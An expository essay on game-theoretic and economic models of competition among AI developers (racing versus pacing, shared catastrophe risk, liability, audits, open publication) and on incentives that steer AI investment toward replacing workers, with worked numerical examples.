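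The two models differ on how the number of developers affects risk, mainly because they assume different sources of danger. If only the most careless developer matters, a sixth developer that is no more careless than the other five adds no risk. That would be true if all developers faced the same hidden limit, as the physicists building the first atomic bombs would have if a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. But AI systems can also fail for reasons particular to one developer, such as a training mistake or a theft. Each new developer then adds a chance of disaster, which makes Polborn's result much less reassuring.

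### Racing when success is worse than nothing

Above the critical number in the 2026 model, firms race even though they would expect to lose by succeeding. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Any company that builds AGI gains 20 if nothing goes wrong, but there is a 20% chance of a disaster in which every company loses 100. Building it is therefore worth 16 − 20, or −4, on average. If nobody built it, everyone would get 0. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a company that stays out gets −20 on average, so it does better by building too.

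*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first released in December 2025) applies this reasoning to the choice of when to deploy. If the disaster in the example caused every company a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, building AGI would be worth −184 and staying out −200. The difference is 16 in both cases, because a company faces the same expected loss from the disaster whether or not it builds. A worse disaster therefore does nothing to deter either company. It only increases the number of situations in which deploying is better than waiting but worse than if neither had deployed, which Tan calls the "suicide region". He also expects that smaller disasters would not stop such a race, because the winner would still take everything.

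The size of the disaster cancels out only if the danger is the same whichever company deploys. It would matter again if a company could make its system safer by waiting a year and its rival would not deploy in the meantime. Tan also assumes that a race is already under way, and contrasts this with a model in which the two sides decide beforehand whether to race and a large enough shared risk can deter both. Third, he assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. The companies in second and third place have kept growing so far, so this assumption fits a possible later stage of AI better than the present one.

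Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to make the company that deploys pay for the harm, which in his two-player model requires a liability of twice the loss that each player would suffer. Tan accepts that no court would exist to enforce this after an existential disaster, but still expects the threat to deter companies beforehand. The second is to share the prize. If the winner in the example had to give half of its prize of 20 to the other company, neither would gain by being first.

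### The condition for accepting a month's delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much safety a developer would have to gain before it agreed to slow down. In the model, each developer chooses what share of its computing to spend on making its models more capable. A larger share brings the final system sooner but leaves less time to learn how to make it safe. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all of them.

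The condition uses five symbols:

- N is the number of developers.
- r is the discount rate, the fraction of a reward's value that a developer loses by receiving it a month later.
- κ (kappa) is the sensitivity of the contest to time. A month's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, with e here the mathematical constant 2.718.
- π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. If the winner gets a prize Π and every developer, winner or not, keeps a business worth B, then π = Π/(Π + NB).
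- V is the value of a month, the amount by which the hazard, added up over the whole period, falls when development takes one month longer.

Suppose that the developers are level and one of them considers waiting another month.

1. The delay lowers the hazard on the developer's own path by V. Each developer accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so the hazard that everyone faces falls by V/N.
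2. The developer receives its reward a month later, which costs it a fraction r of the value.
3. It also loses ground. Its chance of the prize was 1/N and falls by κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying this by Π and dividing by what the developer expected to get, B + Π/N, gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π/N.
4. The delay is worthwhile if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition for a racing developer:

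**V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π**

If a common rule on speed binds every developer, they all wait together. The hazard drops by the full V and no developer falls behind the others, so the only drawback is that the reward comes later. The condition for waiting is then V ≥ r.

Gan's baseline has three developers, with r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. Nr is then 0.75% and κ(N − 1)π is 7.5%, which add up to 8.25%. A racing developer therefore waits another month only if doing so removes about 8.3% of the hazard, as Gan rounds it. Under a common rule, removing 0.25% is enough, about one thirty-third as much.

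If each developer's business is worth $100 billion and the prize is worth $300 billion, each developer expects $200 billion. Waiting a month costs a developer $0.5 billion because the reward comes later and $5 billion because its chance of winning the prize falls by 1.7 percentage points, a total of 2.75% of the $200 billion it expected. To offset that loss, the wait has to lower the total hazard by 2.75%. Because the developer is responsible for only a third of the hazard, it has to remove 8.25% of the hazard on its own path.

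Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive factor does not change which choices are best for the players, as in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In a patent race, a bigger prize justifies more spending on research, but in this model it weakens restraint only if it grows relative to what the losers keep.

### What happens in the simulation

To turn the condition into dates and risks, Gan needs to know how V changes with speed. He models development from a system that can automate the engineering of AI models to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, with computing power doubling every six months. Each month that a dangerous system is in use adds hazard, and so does each step to a stronger system. Safety research reduces both kinds of hazard, and a year of it at the baseline rate cuts all later hazard by almost two thirds.

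| | Share of computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule nearly bans capability research at first. But computing power keeps doubling and grows almost 3,000-fold over 69 months, so 0.06% of the final amount is more than the developer's entire starting supply. Gan assumes that this growth continues whatever the developers do, which seems doubtful because they buy so many chips partly in the hope of winning.

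Restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three adopts the 0.06% share alone, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction a common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a credible commitment, because rivals in their model respond by slowing down too. In Gan's model, a modest slowdown by one developer makes the others speed up if the prize is small relative to the businesses that the losers keep.

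Development is faster in the race than under the common rule for two reasons. Each developer ignores the hazard it imposes on the others (the hazard externality), and each competes for the prize. Gan measures the prize's importance by removing these forces one at a time, and the result depends on the order. The chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race and 6% under the common rule, a gap of 69 points. If he removes the contest for the prize first, the chance falls to 12%, so the contest accounts for 63 points, or 91% of the gap. If he removes the hazard externality first, the chance falls to 33%. Removing the contest then lowers it to 6%, so the contest accounts for 27 points, or 39% of the gap.

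Both calculations are correct. A developer that counts only a third of its hazard gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed, including a better chance of the prize. Much of the damage from each force therefore depends on the other, so no single percentage measures the prize's share. The average over the two orders is 65%, but averaging is a convention and doesn't separate the forces.

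### How much depends on the inputs

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, where they are its members' judgments. He also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing on capability research and chose the value of κ that makes them do so. The simulation therefore shows how strong competition for a prize would have to be if developers raced at that speed, but it can't show that competition would cause them to do so.

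Nobody has measured κ. At the baseline value, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. If κ were half as large, the multiple would be about 1.6, and the three developers would take 29 months, with a 49% chance of catastrophe. Customers have switched easily between OpenAI and Anthropic, which is some reason to favour a lower value. If AI research comes to depend heavily on having the best AI, κ may be higher.

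The prize's role depends even more on the level of danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest explains 69% or 20% of the gap, depending on the order in which the factors are considered, and 44% on average. Below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed speed, because impatience and the hazard externality already push developers beyond it. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a chance of 5% to 10%. He thinks the figure for development at full speed should be higher than general estimates of AI risk, which is reasonable. But in the model, developers whose own estimates match the surveys would exceed the assumed speed even without a prize.

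Slowing down helps only if safety research makes progress in the meantime. When Gan sets that progress to zero, V becomes negative, because a longer period then only adds months of exposure to a dangerous system. Neither a race nor a common rule would slow development in that case. If safety research can achieve little until much stronger models exist, delay would help less than the table suggests, though Gan's assumption of steady progress is no better established than this one.

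In Gan's model, developers also earn nothing from using computing power to serve customers, so they lose no sales revenue by using it for research. Counting that revenue would give them a reason to do less research. But better models attract more customers straight away, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's changing revenues show, which is a reason to do more. It is not clear which effect is larger. The common rule in the model also serves only the developers' joint profits. It leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which would favour going slower still, and what the public would lose by waiting for useful systems.

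His results on the number of developers also depend on how hazard changes with that number. If the industry's total hazard at a given speed stays the same however many developers there are, two developers accept a month's delay for 5% of hazard, three for 8.3% and four for 10.6%. If each additional developer brings its own hazard instead, each one may slow down as the number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated, from one developer to five.

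### Open publication and the White House Accord

Gan finds that one way to end the race without limiting speed is for every developer to publish all its research on capabilities at once. Nobody could then get ahead, so there would be no point in competing for the prize on speed. Each developer's research would also bring everyone's system closer and raise everyone's hazard in the same proportion, so a developer deciding whether to speed up would weigh the whole hazard against the whole gain in time. It would accept a month's delay if V ≥ r, the same condition as under a common rule.

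This is consistent with the finding that knowing a rival's capability can be dangerous. A developer that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners, and receiving its rival's results removes that reason because it is no longer behind.

Real releases fall short of this ideal. A developer that delays publication by a few months gets a head start for that long. Developers also keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever is published. Open-weight models are an even weaker form of sharing, because a finished model's parameters do not reveal everything its developer learnt while making it.

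Another problem with Gan's model is that the shared frontier advances with the average of the developers' efforts, so three developers who publish everything go no faster than one working alone at the same rate. In practice, they could avoid repeating one another's experiments and build on one another's discoveries. Publication would then weaken the incentive to race but make each hour of research more productive, so development might slow much less than the model predicts.

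Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. He concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each developer can still choose its speed, which leaves the 8.3% condition unchanged. Making the same controls compulsory would not change this either.

Audits could still lower the risk by making developers do more safety research. When Gan raises safety research from 5% to 25% of computing at every developer, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. Part of the benefit is lost because developers respond by moving all their remaining computing into capability research. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. This conclusion about audits follows almost directly from the assumption that they affect only safety effort.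 An auditor who could delay a release would affect speed as well. Gan also says his model does not measure how well audits would work.

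## Economic models in which rivals hold back

In Gan's model, each developer chooses its research effort once, so it cannot respond if a rival slows down. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms watch each other and change speed at any moment. They find conditions under which both firms hold back out of self-interest, without a common rule or a regulator.

### Racing and pacing along a safety line

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability, A, is the sum of its past speeds. A safety line, which represents the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the line. Once the leader crosses it, both firms face a hazard that depends on how far above the line the leader is, and a disaster permanently ends the profits of both. If the leader pauses while above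 the line, the danger continues until the line catches up with its existing system.

Until a disaster happens, firm i, whose rival is firm j, earns profit at the rate

**exp(αA_i − βA_j)**

Here α measures how much a firm's own progress adds to its profit, and β measures how much its rival's progress takes away. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, its speed depends on its position. A firm that is behind races until it catches up. A firm that is ahead may race a little further, but then pauses until the safety line or its rival reaches it. Firms that are level race up to the safety line and then advance with it at speed g. If they are already above the line, they pause, unless they are so far above it that waiting is not worthwhile. In that case, even firms following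 the pacing strategy race forever, so restraint has to begin before they get that far above the line.

Suppose both firms are level and on the line. A profit that grows at rate x and is discounted at rate r is worth 1/(r − x) times its current level. If the firms pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no hazard, so each firm is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). If they race, their profits grow at α − β, but a hazard λ works like extra discounting, so each is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is at least as good for both when

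**λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)**

The right-hand side is the growth each firm gives up when both slow from 1 to g. The actual hazard can rise as the firms move away from the line, so λ is an effective hazard, meaning the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

Fudenberg and Koh do not fix the unit of time in their numerical example. If the unit is ten years, a firm's own racing raises its profit at a rate of 20% a year, its rival's racing lowers it at a rate of 10% a year, and the discount rate is 30% a year. Safety advances at half the firms' top speed. The hazard starts at zero and rises by 3.2 percentage points with each year of racing, which gives an effective hazard of 9% a year. Pacing is then worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05), or 4 years of current profit, and racing is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.10 + 0.09), or about 3.4 years. The chance of a disaster within ten years is 80% if the firms race and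 zero if they pace.

### Three levels of danger

Even if both firms would be better off pacing, each might still gain by racing instead. Whether it does depends on two cut-offs. The lower one, (1 − g)(α − β), is the condition just derived. The upper one, (1 − g)α, applies to a firm that slows down alone. Its rival keeps racing and taking away profit at rate β, so the firm that slows gives up the whole of (1 − g)α.

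| Effective hazard | Equilibria | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, with no lasting pacing from the line | Below 5% a year |
| Between the two cut-offs | Both racing and pacing | 5% to 10% a year |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but no longer racing | Above 10% a year |

The middle row is a stag hunt. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a simpler game with the same pattern. Its thresholds are at 51.5% and 92.1%, measured as the maximum risk of losing everything through unsafe development.

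In the top row, level firms on the line earn more when both race than when both pace, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. They would race even if they could sign a binding contract with each other. The public might still want them to slow down, since the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society.

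With a hazard of 9%, the example is in the middle row, where a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose the leader is on the safety line and has a lead worth one year of racing. If it paces, its rival catches up after two years. If the rival then keeps racing and the leader has to resume racing, the attempt is worth 3.40 years of the leader's current profit, compared with 3.45 from racing throughout. If the rival paces after catching up, the attempt is worth 3.70. The leader should therefore try pacing if it thinks its rival is at least 17% likely to join in.

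That result depends largely on the hazard being close to the upper cut-off. If the effective hazard were below about 7% a year, this leader would rather keep its lead than pace, even if it were certain its rival would pace too. This threshold is higher than the 5% cut-off for level firms because a firm with a lead has more to lose by pacing.

A lower hazard makes pacing less likely. If safety researchers cut the hazard in the example from 9% to 4.5%, racing becomes worth slightly more than pacing, so the firms race and face a risk they had avoided entirely. Research that makes the safety line advance faster makes pacing more likely, because the firms give up less growth by following the line. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when the line moves almost as fast as the firms can.

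Threats do not widen the range in which the firms can pace. Each firm could promise to pace as long as the other does and to race forever after any breach. Provided the hazard never rises above the upper cut-off, these promises sustain permanent pacing only if both firms prefer permanent pacing to racing, which is the same condition that defines the lower cut-off.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

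A developer's best system may be one that it hasn't released. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a system and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that secretly starts racing can use this time to build a lead. In an example with a two-year lag and safety moving at half speed, the firm gains a lead worth one year of racing before its rival finds out. The rival may then race too, but it can't close the gap. Until disaster strikes, the cheating firm's profit stays about 10% higher than it would be if the two were level.

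The longest lag the firms can tolerate depends on the hazard. Suppose the hazard is constant above the line and the other figures stay the same. If it is 10% a year or more, the firms can pace whatever the lag. At 9% they can pace with a lag of up to six years, and at 6% with a lag of only about ten and a half months. Below 5% they won't pace at all. With a hazard of 6% and a lag of a year, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither could trust the other to do so. A common rule is meant to solve this problem.

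Outside evaluators who work inside each company and report on unreleased models would shorten the lag before rivals learn what it is doing. In the one-off race that Armstrong and his co-authors modelled, such information made teams cut more corners. But when firms can respond to each other over time, each has less reason to cheat if its rival will soon find out. Real developers respond to one another, which favours openness, though a developer close to a final, decisive advantage would be in something more like the one-off race.

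To hold back, firms also need some confidence that their rivals are rational. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop but never restart. If news of a stop travels too slowly, a firm that stops can't expect its rival to follow in time, and there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm thinks the other is too unlikely to be rational, this happens in every equilibrium. With more confidence, stopping at once also becomes an equilibrium, and with enough confidence two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

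### Releasing too early and waiting too long

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, ask when firms will release a system they have already built. Two firms can each release in the first of two periods or wait for the second. Neither knows whether its own system is safe. If a firm releases in the first period, everyone learns whether its system is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe system before the second. If it waits, it can test the system privately, but the tests may miss a danger. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives later.

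Suppose that a safe system earns $100 billion per period, that an unsafe one costs its owner $100 billion in damages, and that each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe. Tests find every danger. A firm that releases alone in the first period expects to lose $10 billion, because its expected earnings are $45 billion and its expected damages are $55 billion. If both firms release, they share the market and the damages, so each expects to lose $5 billion. On first-period results alone, both would be better off testing first. But releasing early also brings a larger share of the second-period market if both systems prove safe. The table shows the net effect in billions of dollars, calculated from Choi and his co-authors' formulas.

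| | Gain in later market share | Releasing if the rival waits | Releasing if the rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical risks, first firm keeps 80% | 13.5 | +3.5 | +8.5 |
| Independent risks, first firm keeps 80% | 6.1 | −3.9 | +1.1 |
| Independent risks, first firm keeps 60% | 2.0 | −8.0 | −3.0 |

In the first case, each firm releases early no matter what its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the firms together lose $10 billion by not waiting. In the third case, both firms wait.

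In the second case, fear of missing out drives early release. A firm waits if it expects its rival to wait, but releases if it expects its rival to release, because waiting would make it late to the market and because sharing the market halves its expected loss in the first period. Both outcomes are equilibria, and both firms prefer the one in which they wait. Choi and colleagues find that including such cases greatly expands the conditions under which firms may release too early. A firm's credible announcement that it will wait could be enough to prevent early release in this case, but would have no effect in the first.

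The first two rows differ because of how similar the systems are. AI developers use similar methods, so a flaw in one model may well exist in another. If the two systems are always safe or unsafe together, the chance that both are safe is 45%, compared with 20% if their risks are independent. Similar systems are therefore more likely to compete in the second period, which makes an early lead more valuable.

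Similarity can also make firms wait, because each can learn from a rival's release whether its own system is safe. Suppose the two systems share the same risk, the chance of danger is 60%, tests find a danger 80% of the time, and the first firm keeps only 60% of the market. If both firms wait, each can expect to earn $9.2 billion, for a total of $18.4 billion. If at least one releases early, the expected total rises to $20 billion. But a firm that releases alone can expect only $4 billion of that, while its rival learns from the result and can expect $16 billion. Neither firm wants to release first, so both wait.

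"Too long" here means longer than would maximise the firms' joint profit. Choi and colleagues show that society does best when both firms wait, provided that a disaster would do very great harm to everyone else and the two periods count about equally. Releasing a system early to find out whether it is dangerous exposes the public to any harm it causes.

### What liability can change

If the law makes firms pay more for disasters, releasing early becomes less attractive. In the first row of the table, once damages exceed about $106 billion, each firm's best choice depends on what its rival does, and fear of missing out can still lead both to release. Above about $131 billion, both wait. A moderate rise in damages can therefore change the outcome, provided the firms can pay them.

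Making a firm pay for all the harm would be too much in this model, because the firm receives only part of the benefit when things go well. Choi and colleagues find that a single firm's interests match society's when its liability is

**L = D/(1 + C)**

where D is the harm to society and C is the consumers' gain from a safe system as a multiple of the firm's profit. If consumers gain twice as much as the firm and a disaster would cost $900 billion, the right liability is $300 billion. Competition can undermine this, because even when liability makes the firms' joint interest match society's, each may still gain by releasing before the other. The remaining options are to reduce the advantage of being first, to encourage more varied designs, or to regulate releases directly. Support for open-weight models could reduce that advantage by giving customers cheaper alternatives, though a model that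 anyone has downloaded is also one that nobody can recall.

Liability works badly for the worst disasters, when the damages would exceed what the company can pay. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence of this problem in environmental law and some evidence that compulsory insurance helps. Because the company pays premiums before any disaster, they could influence decisions that the prospect of a later lawsuit would not. But an insurer would have to estimate the risk, and it too has limited assets. Courts also need to identify who caused the harm, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that firms have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

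In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), fines and audits increase spending on safety without a disaster having to happen first, but they also reduce the profits from AI, which may slow its adoption. The model leaves out catastrophic risk, so it is better evidence about ordinary faults that cost customers money than about catastrophes.

### The assumptions behind restraint

These models reach different results partly because they differ in who bears the harm. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm whose rival releases an unsafe system may gain a monopoly. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the same event ruins both firms, so each has a reason to prevent it. But a shared disaster isn't enough to produce restraint. In Tan's model, it deters nobody because staying out doesn't reduce the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm can reduce the danger by slowing down, because only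 the most capable system creates it and a slower rival needs time to catch up. If a rival could catch up almost at once, slowing down alone would add very little safety.

It matters whether firms can reverse their decisions, both to pause and to release. A firm loses less by pausing if it can resume, and the threat to resume gives its rival a reason to keep pausing. The pauses that OpenAI announced in 2026 were of this kind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that mutual restraint between countries also requires a credible ability to restart. Monitoring must also be strong enough to deter cheating but cost less than the countries gain from cooperating. For releases, Choi and his co-authors assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system without further harm. If it can't, an early release is much less useful as an experiment.

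Both main models have only two firms. With more firms, there would be more progress to observe and more chances that one refuses to slow down, though the earlier models disagree about how the number of firms affects total risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing by a developer far behind the leader would do no harm until it caught up.

The most important assumption is probably that the firms agree about the danger. Suppose one firm in the numerical example thinks the effective hazard is 9% a year and the other thinks it is 4%. The second firm expects to earn more from racing than from pacing, so it races even if each firm can see everything the other does. The first firm's best response is then to race as well, because 9% is below the upper cut-off of 10%. One sceptical firm is therefore enough to end the pacing, and inspections or promises will not restore it unless they change that firm's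 estimate of the hazard or its payoffs.

An evaluator could check this by asking each developer privately for its estimated chance of disaster over the next year, first at its planned speed and then at half that speed. The difference matters more than either answer alone. Overall estimates, such as the 5% to 10% in the surveys that Gan cites, are hard to compare with a yearly cut-off. Developers may misreport their beliefs, either to persuade rivals to slow down or to reassure investors. Their decisions would be better evidence, such as whether they delay profitable models when tests find a danger or accept inspections that would expose cheating.

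The evaluator would also need to know how much profit developers would lose by slowing down. Their accounts could show how their own releases and their rivals' affect sales. If racing doubled both firms' profits every year and pacing halved the growth rate, the lower cut-off would be about 0.35, equivalent to a 29% chance of disaster within a year. Growth that fast can't last, and the model requires a discount rate higher than the firms' joint growth rate, so this figure is too high as a long-term estimate. But Anthropic's revenue has recently grown even faster, which suggests that a developer might need to believe the danger is both large and near before choosing to slow down. The speed of the safety line is harder to measure, because researchers have no agreed unit for comparing progress in safety with progress in capability.

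## Why investment goes to replacing workers

The models of racing and pacing treat progress in AI as a single quantity, so they leave open what kind of AI developers will build. Economists study this choice as directed technical change. In this theory, people invent whatever promises the most profit, so wages and taxes influence which machines exist as well as which ones companies buy.

### Where an invention saves the most

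John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when something firms need becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) added that market size also matters, because an inventor earns more from a machine that more firms can use. For a system that does human work, the wage determines how much a customer can save on each job, and the number of workers determines how many such jobs there are. The wage multiplied by the number of workers is the wage bill, which is why AI developers measure their market by the value of work.

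But high wages also favour augmentation. Suppose an employer has ten analysts on $100,000 each and buys a tool that doubles what each can do. If there is no extra work, the employer needs only five analysts and saves $500,000 by cutting the other five jobs, even though the tool's maker would call it augmentation. If the employer can sell twice as much analysis at the old price, the tool is worth at least $1 million and nobody has to leave. A system that replaces all ten analysts is worth $1 million in either case, before its running costs. Replacement therefore has the advantage where employers cannot sell more work.

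Taxes add to this advantage. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%, and equipment and software at about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. Suppose taxes add 25% to the cost of a worker who earns $100,000 and 5% to the cost of a machine that does the same job for $110,000. The worker then costs the employer $125,000 and the machine costs $115,500, so the employer chooses the machine even though it uses more resources. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) adds that AI systems need no healthcare and work at any hour, and that top lawyers often charge more than $1,000 an hour.

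Some of the best evidence that labour costs affect which technologies people invent comes from ageing workforces. Acemoglu and Restrepo found in *Demographics and Automation* (2022) that countries with faster-ageing workforces adopted more industrial robots and developed more automation technology. The age of today's workers depends mostly on birth rates decades ago, so robot adoption is very unlikely to have caused the ageing.

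### "The wrong kind of AI" and the "Turing trap"

Acemoglu and Restrepo think investment has tilted too far towards replacing workers. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), they contrast AI that takes over tasks with AI that creates new ones for people, such as software that helps teachers adapt lessons to each pupil. They worry most about "so-so" automation, which is just cheap enough to replace a worker but barely raises productivity. If a machine costs 2% less than the worker it replaces, the worker loses a whole salary, while the employer and its customers gain only the 2% saving.

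Erik Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* (2022) argues that researchers, managers and governments all have excessive incentives to favour machines that imitate people. The trap, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human, is that workers whom a machine can replace lose bargaining power, and eventually the political influence they would need to change course. Brynjolfsson also thinks augmenting workers could create more value in the long run, because a machine that only copies people does nothing that people can't already do.

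Automation can lower prices and create new work, but it doesn't do so in every trade. If AI halves the price of bookkeeping, small firms that did their own accounts may start to pay for it, and existing customers have money left to spend on other things. According to Tawil, 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. But he also gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one supervisor, and doesn't sell more groceries as a result. He also mentions the hand-weavers of the early nineteenth century, whose wages and employment fell sharply after the mechanised loom spread.

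The reply concerns what happens to workers afterwards, and is compatible with developers having strong reasons to build replacements.

### How competition produces too much automation

A company that replaces its staff also removes some of its own industry's customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, ask why companies that can see this would go ahead anyway. In their model, N identical firms sell to the same market, and each chooses what share of its jobs to automate, here called a. Three quantities determine the choice:

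- s is the saving on each automated job, the wage minus the cost of the AI.
- ℓ is the amount of sales that the whole industry loses for each automated job. It equals the wage, times the share of that wage which the displaced worker fails to recover elsewhere, times the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products.
- k measures how quickly jobs become harder to automate. The cost of fitting AI into the next job is k × a, so the easiest jobs cost almost nothing and the last one costs k.

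If a firm automates one more job, it saves s and pays k × a. The industry loses sales of ℓ, but the N firms share the market equally, so the firm itself loses only ℓ/N. It stops automating when the saving no longer exceeds the two costs, at

**a = (s − ℓ/N)/k**

If the firms chose one rate together to maximise their joint profit, they would count the whole loss and stop at

**a = (s − ℓ)/k**

The difference is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which is zero for a monopolist and grows with the number of firms. The first formula does not include rivals' choices, so knowing exactly how much the others will automate would not change a firm's best choice. The structure resembles the hazard externality in Gan's model, except that the harm is lost customers rather than a catastrophe.

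In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, AI costs 30% of the wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their pay, workers spend half their income in the industry, and there are very many firms. With a wage of $100,000, the saving per automated job (s) is $70,000 and the industry's lost sales per automated job (ℓ) are $35,000. If k is $100,000, competing firms automate 70% of jobs, twice the 35% that would be best for them jointly. A different k would change both rates but not their ratio, as long as neither reaches 100%. At 35%, each firm earns $6,125 more profit a year, per original job, than it would without AI. At 70%, its profit is the same as without AI.

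Having fewer firms helps only a little, since seven would still automate 65%. A voluntary pact covering half of a large industry would cut its members' automation to 52.5%, while the other firms stayed at 70%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated job, $35,000 in this example, fully corrects the problem. A universal basic income would raise a firm's sales by the same amount however much the firm automated, so it would not change the incentive to automate.

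### Displaced workers' income and spending

The result depends heavily on what happens to the people who lose their jobs. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the other figures from the example.

| Assumption | Sales lost per automated job | Best joint rate | Competitive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $35,000 | 35% | 70% |
| Displaced workers recover 70% of their pay | $15,000 | 55% | 70% |
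| They recover all of it | $0 | 70% | 70% |
| They find jobs that pay 20% more | −$10,000 | 80% | 70% |
| Workers spend 10% of income in the industry | $7,000 | 63% | 70% |
| Workers spend 90% of income in the industry | $63,000 | 7% | 70% |

If displaced workers end up in better jobs, competing firms automate too little, because each firm receives only a small part of those workers' extra spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think displaced workers are unlikely to find better jobs, citing research that they have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. That research covers only people who lost their jobs, and total pay in an economy can rise even when their earnings fall. If the workers' share of national income fell from 60% to 45%, total pay would still rise as long as output grew by more than a third.

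The assumption that workers spend their pay on their own industry's products is weaker for a single industry. Paralegals buy very little corporate legal advice, so a law firm that lays them off loses almost no clients. Across the whole economy, workers do spend most of their pay on firms' products, which makes the problem look worse, but the assumption that owners spend nothing is then harder to justify. With seven firms whose owners spent half their profits in the industry, the competitive rate would fall only from 65% to about 61%, which favours the paper's conclusion. The model also assumes that none of the $30,000 paid for each AI worker is spent on the industry's products. If chipmakers, electricians and AI developers spent half of it on them, the best joint rate would rise to 50%.

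The most doubtful part of the argument is how it measures loss. In the basic model, firms produce as much after automating as before, so when spending falls, prices fall until customers can buy the same quantity. The remaining customers gain from lower prices what the firms lose in revenue. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that measuring in money understates consumers' gains when they discuss more productive AI. A worker who has lost 70% of her income is still much worse off, but the claim that over-automation is pure waste and hurts everyone is less secure than the claim that firms ignore some of its effects.

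The model also does not explain why firms would choose automation over augmentation, because it gives them only two options for each job, a person or an AI system. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention as a possible extension that firms in such a race might invest too much in AI that replaces labour. They also say that job losses have not reached the scale at which the effect would show. If the effect does appear, they expect an unusual combination of mass layoffs and falling profits, most likely in industries with many small competitors.

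### What companies build and what customers use

Some companies say they aim for full automation. OpenAI's charter comes close to this in its definition of AGI. Mechanize, a start-up launched in 2025, says outright that it wants to automate the whole economy, and it builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can practise office jobs. Anthropic instead writes in its prospectus of making knowledge workers more productive. Such statements are weak evidence, because a company may say what its investors or future regulators want to hear.

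In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao and colleagues at Stanford asked 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks from their own jobs. Workers welcomed automation for 46% of the tasks, mostly because it would free time for more valuable work. The researchers then matched the tasks to companies backed by Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, and found that 41% of the matches were with tasks that workers had little wish to automate. Start-ups picking at random would have chosen such tasks about half the time, so these companies seem to pay some attention to workers' wishes, or to find it profitable to automate the same tedious tasks. Employers usually decide what to buy, so a much closer match would be surprising.

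Anthropic classifies conversations with its model, Claude, as automation or augmentation. Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little or no further input ("translate this document") or only sends it back for changes. In early 2025, 43% of use was automation and 57% augmentation, according to SD Times' *Anthropic releases dataset that provides insight into how AI is influencing labor*. By September, Anthropic was reporting about 50% automation on its chat service. For November 2025, it reported 45% automation and 52% augmentation. Its June 2026 report gives no overall split, and Anthropic had not published a newer one by mid-November.

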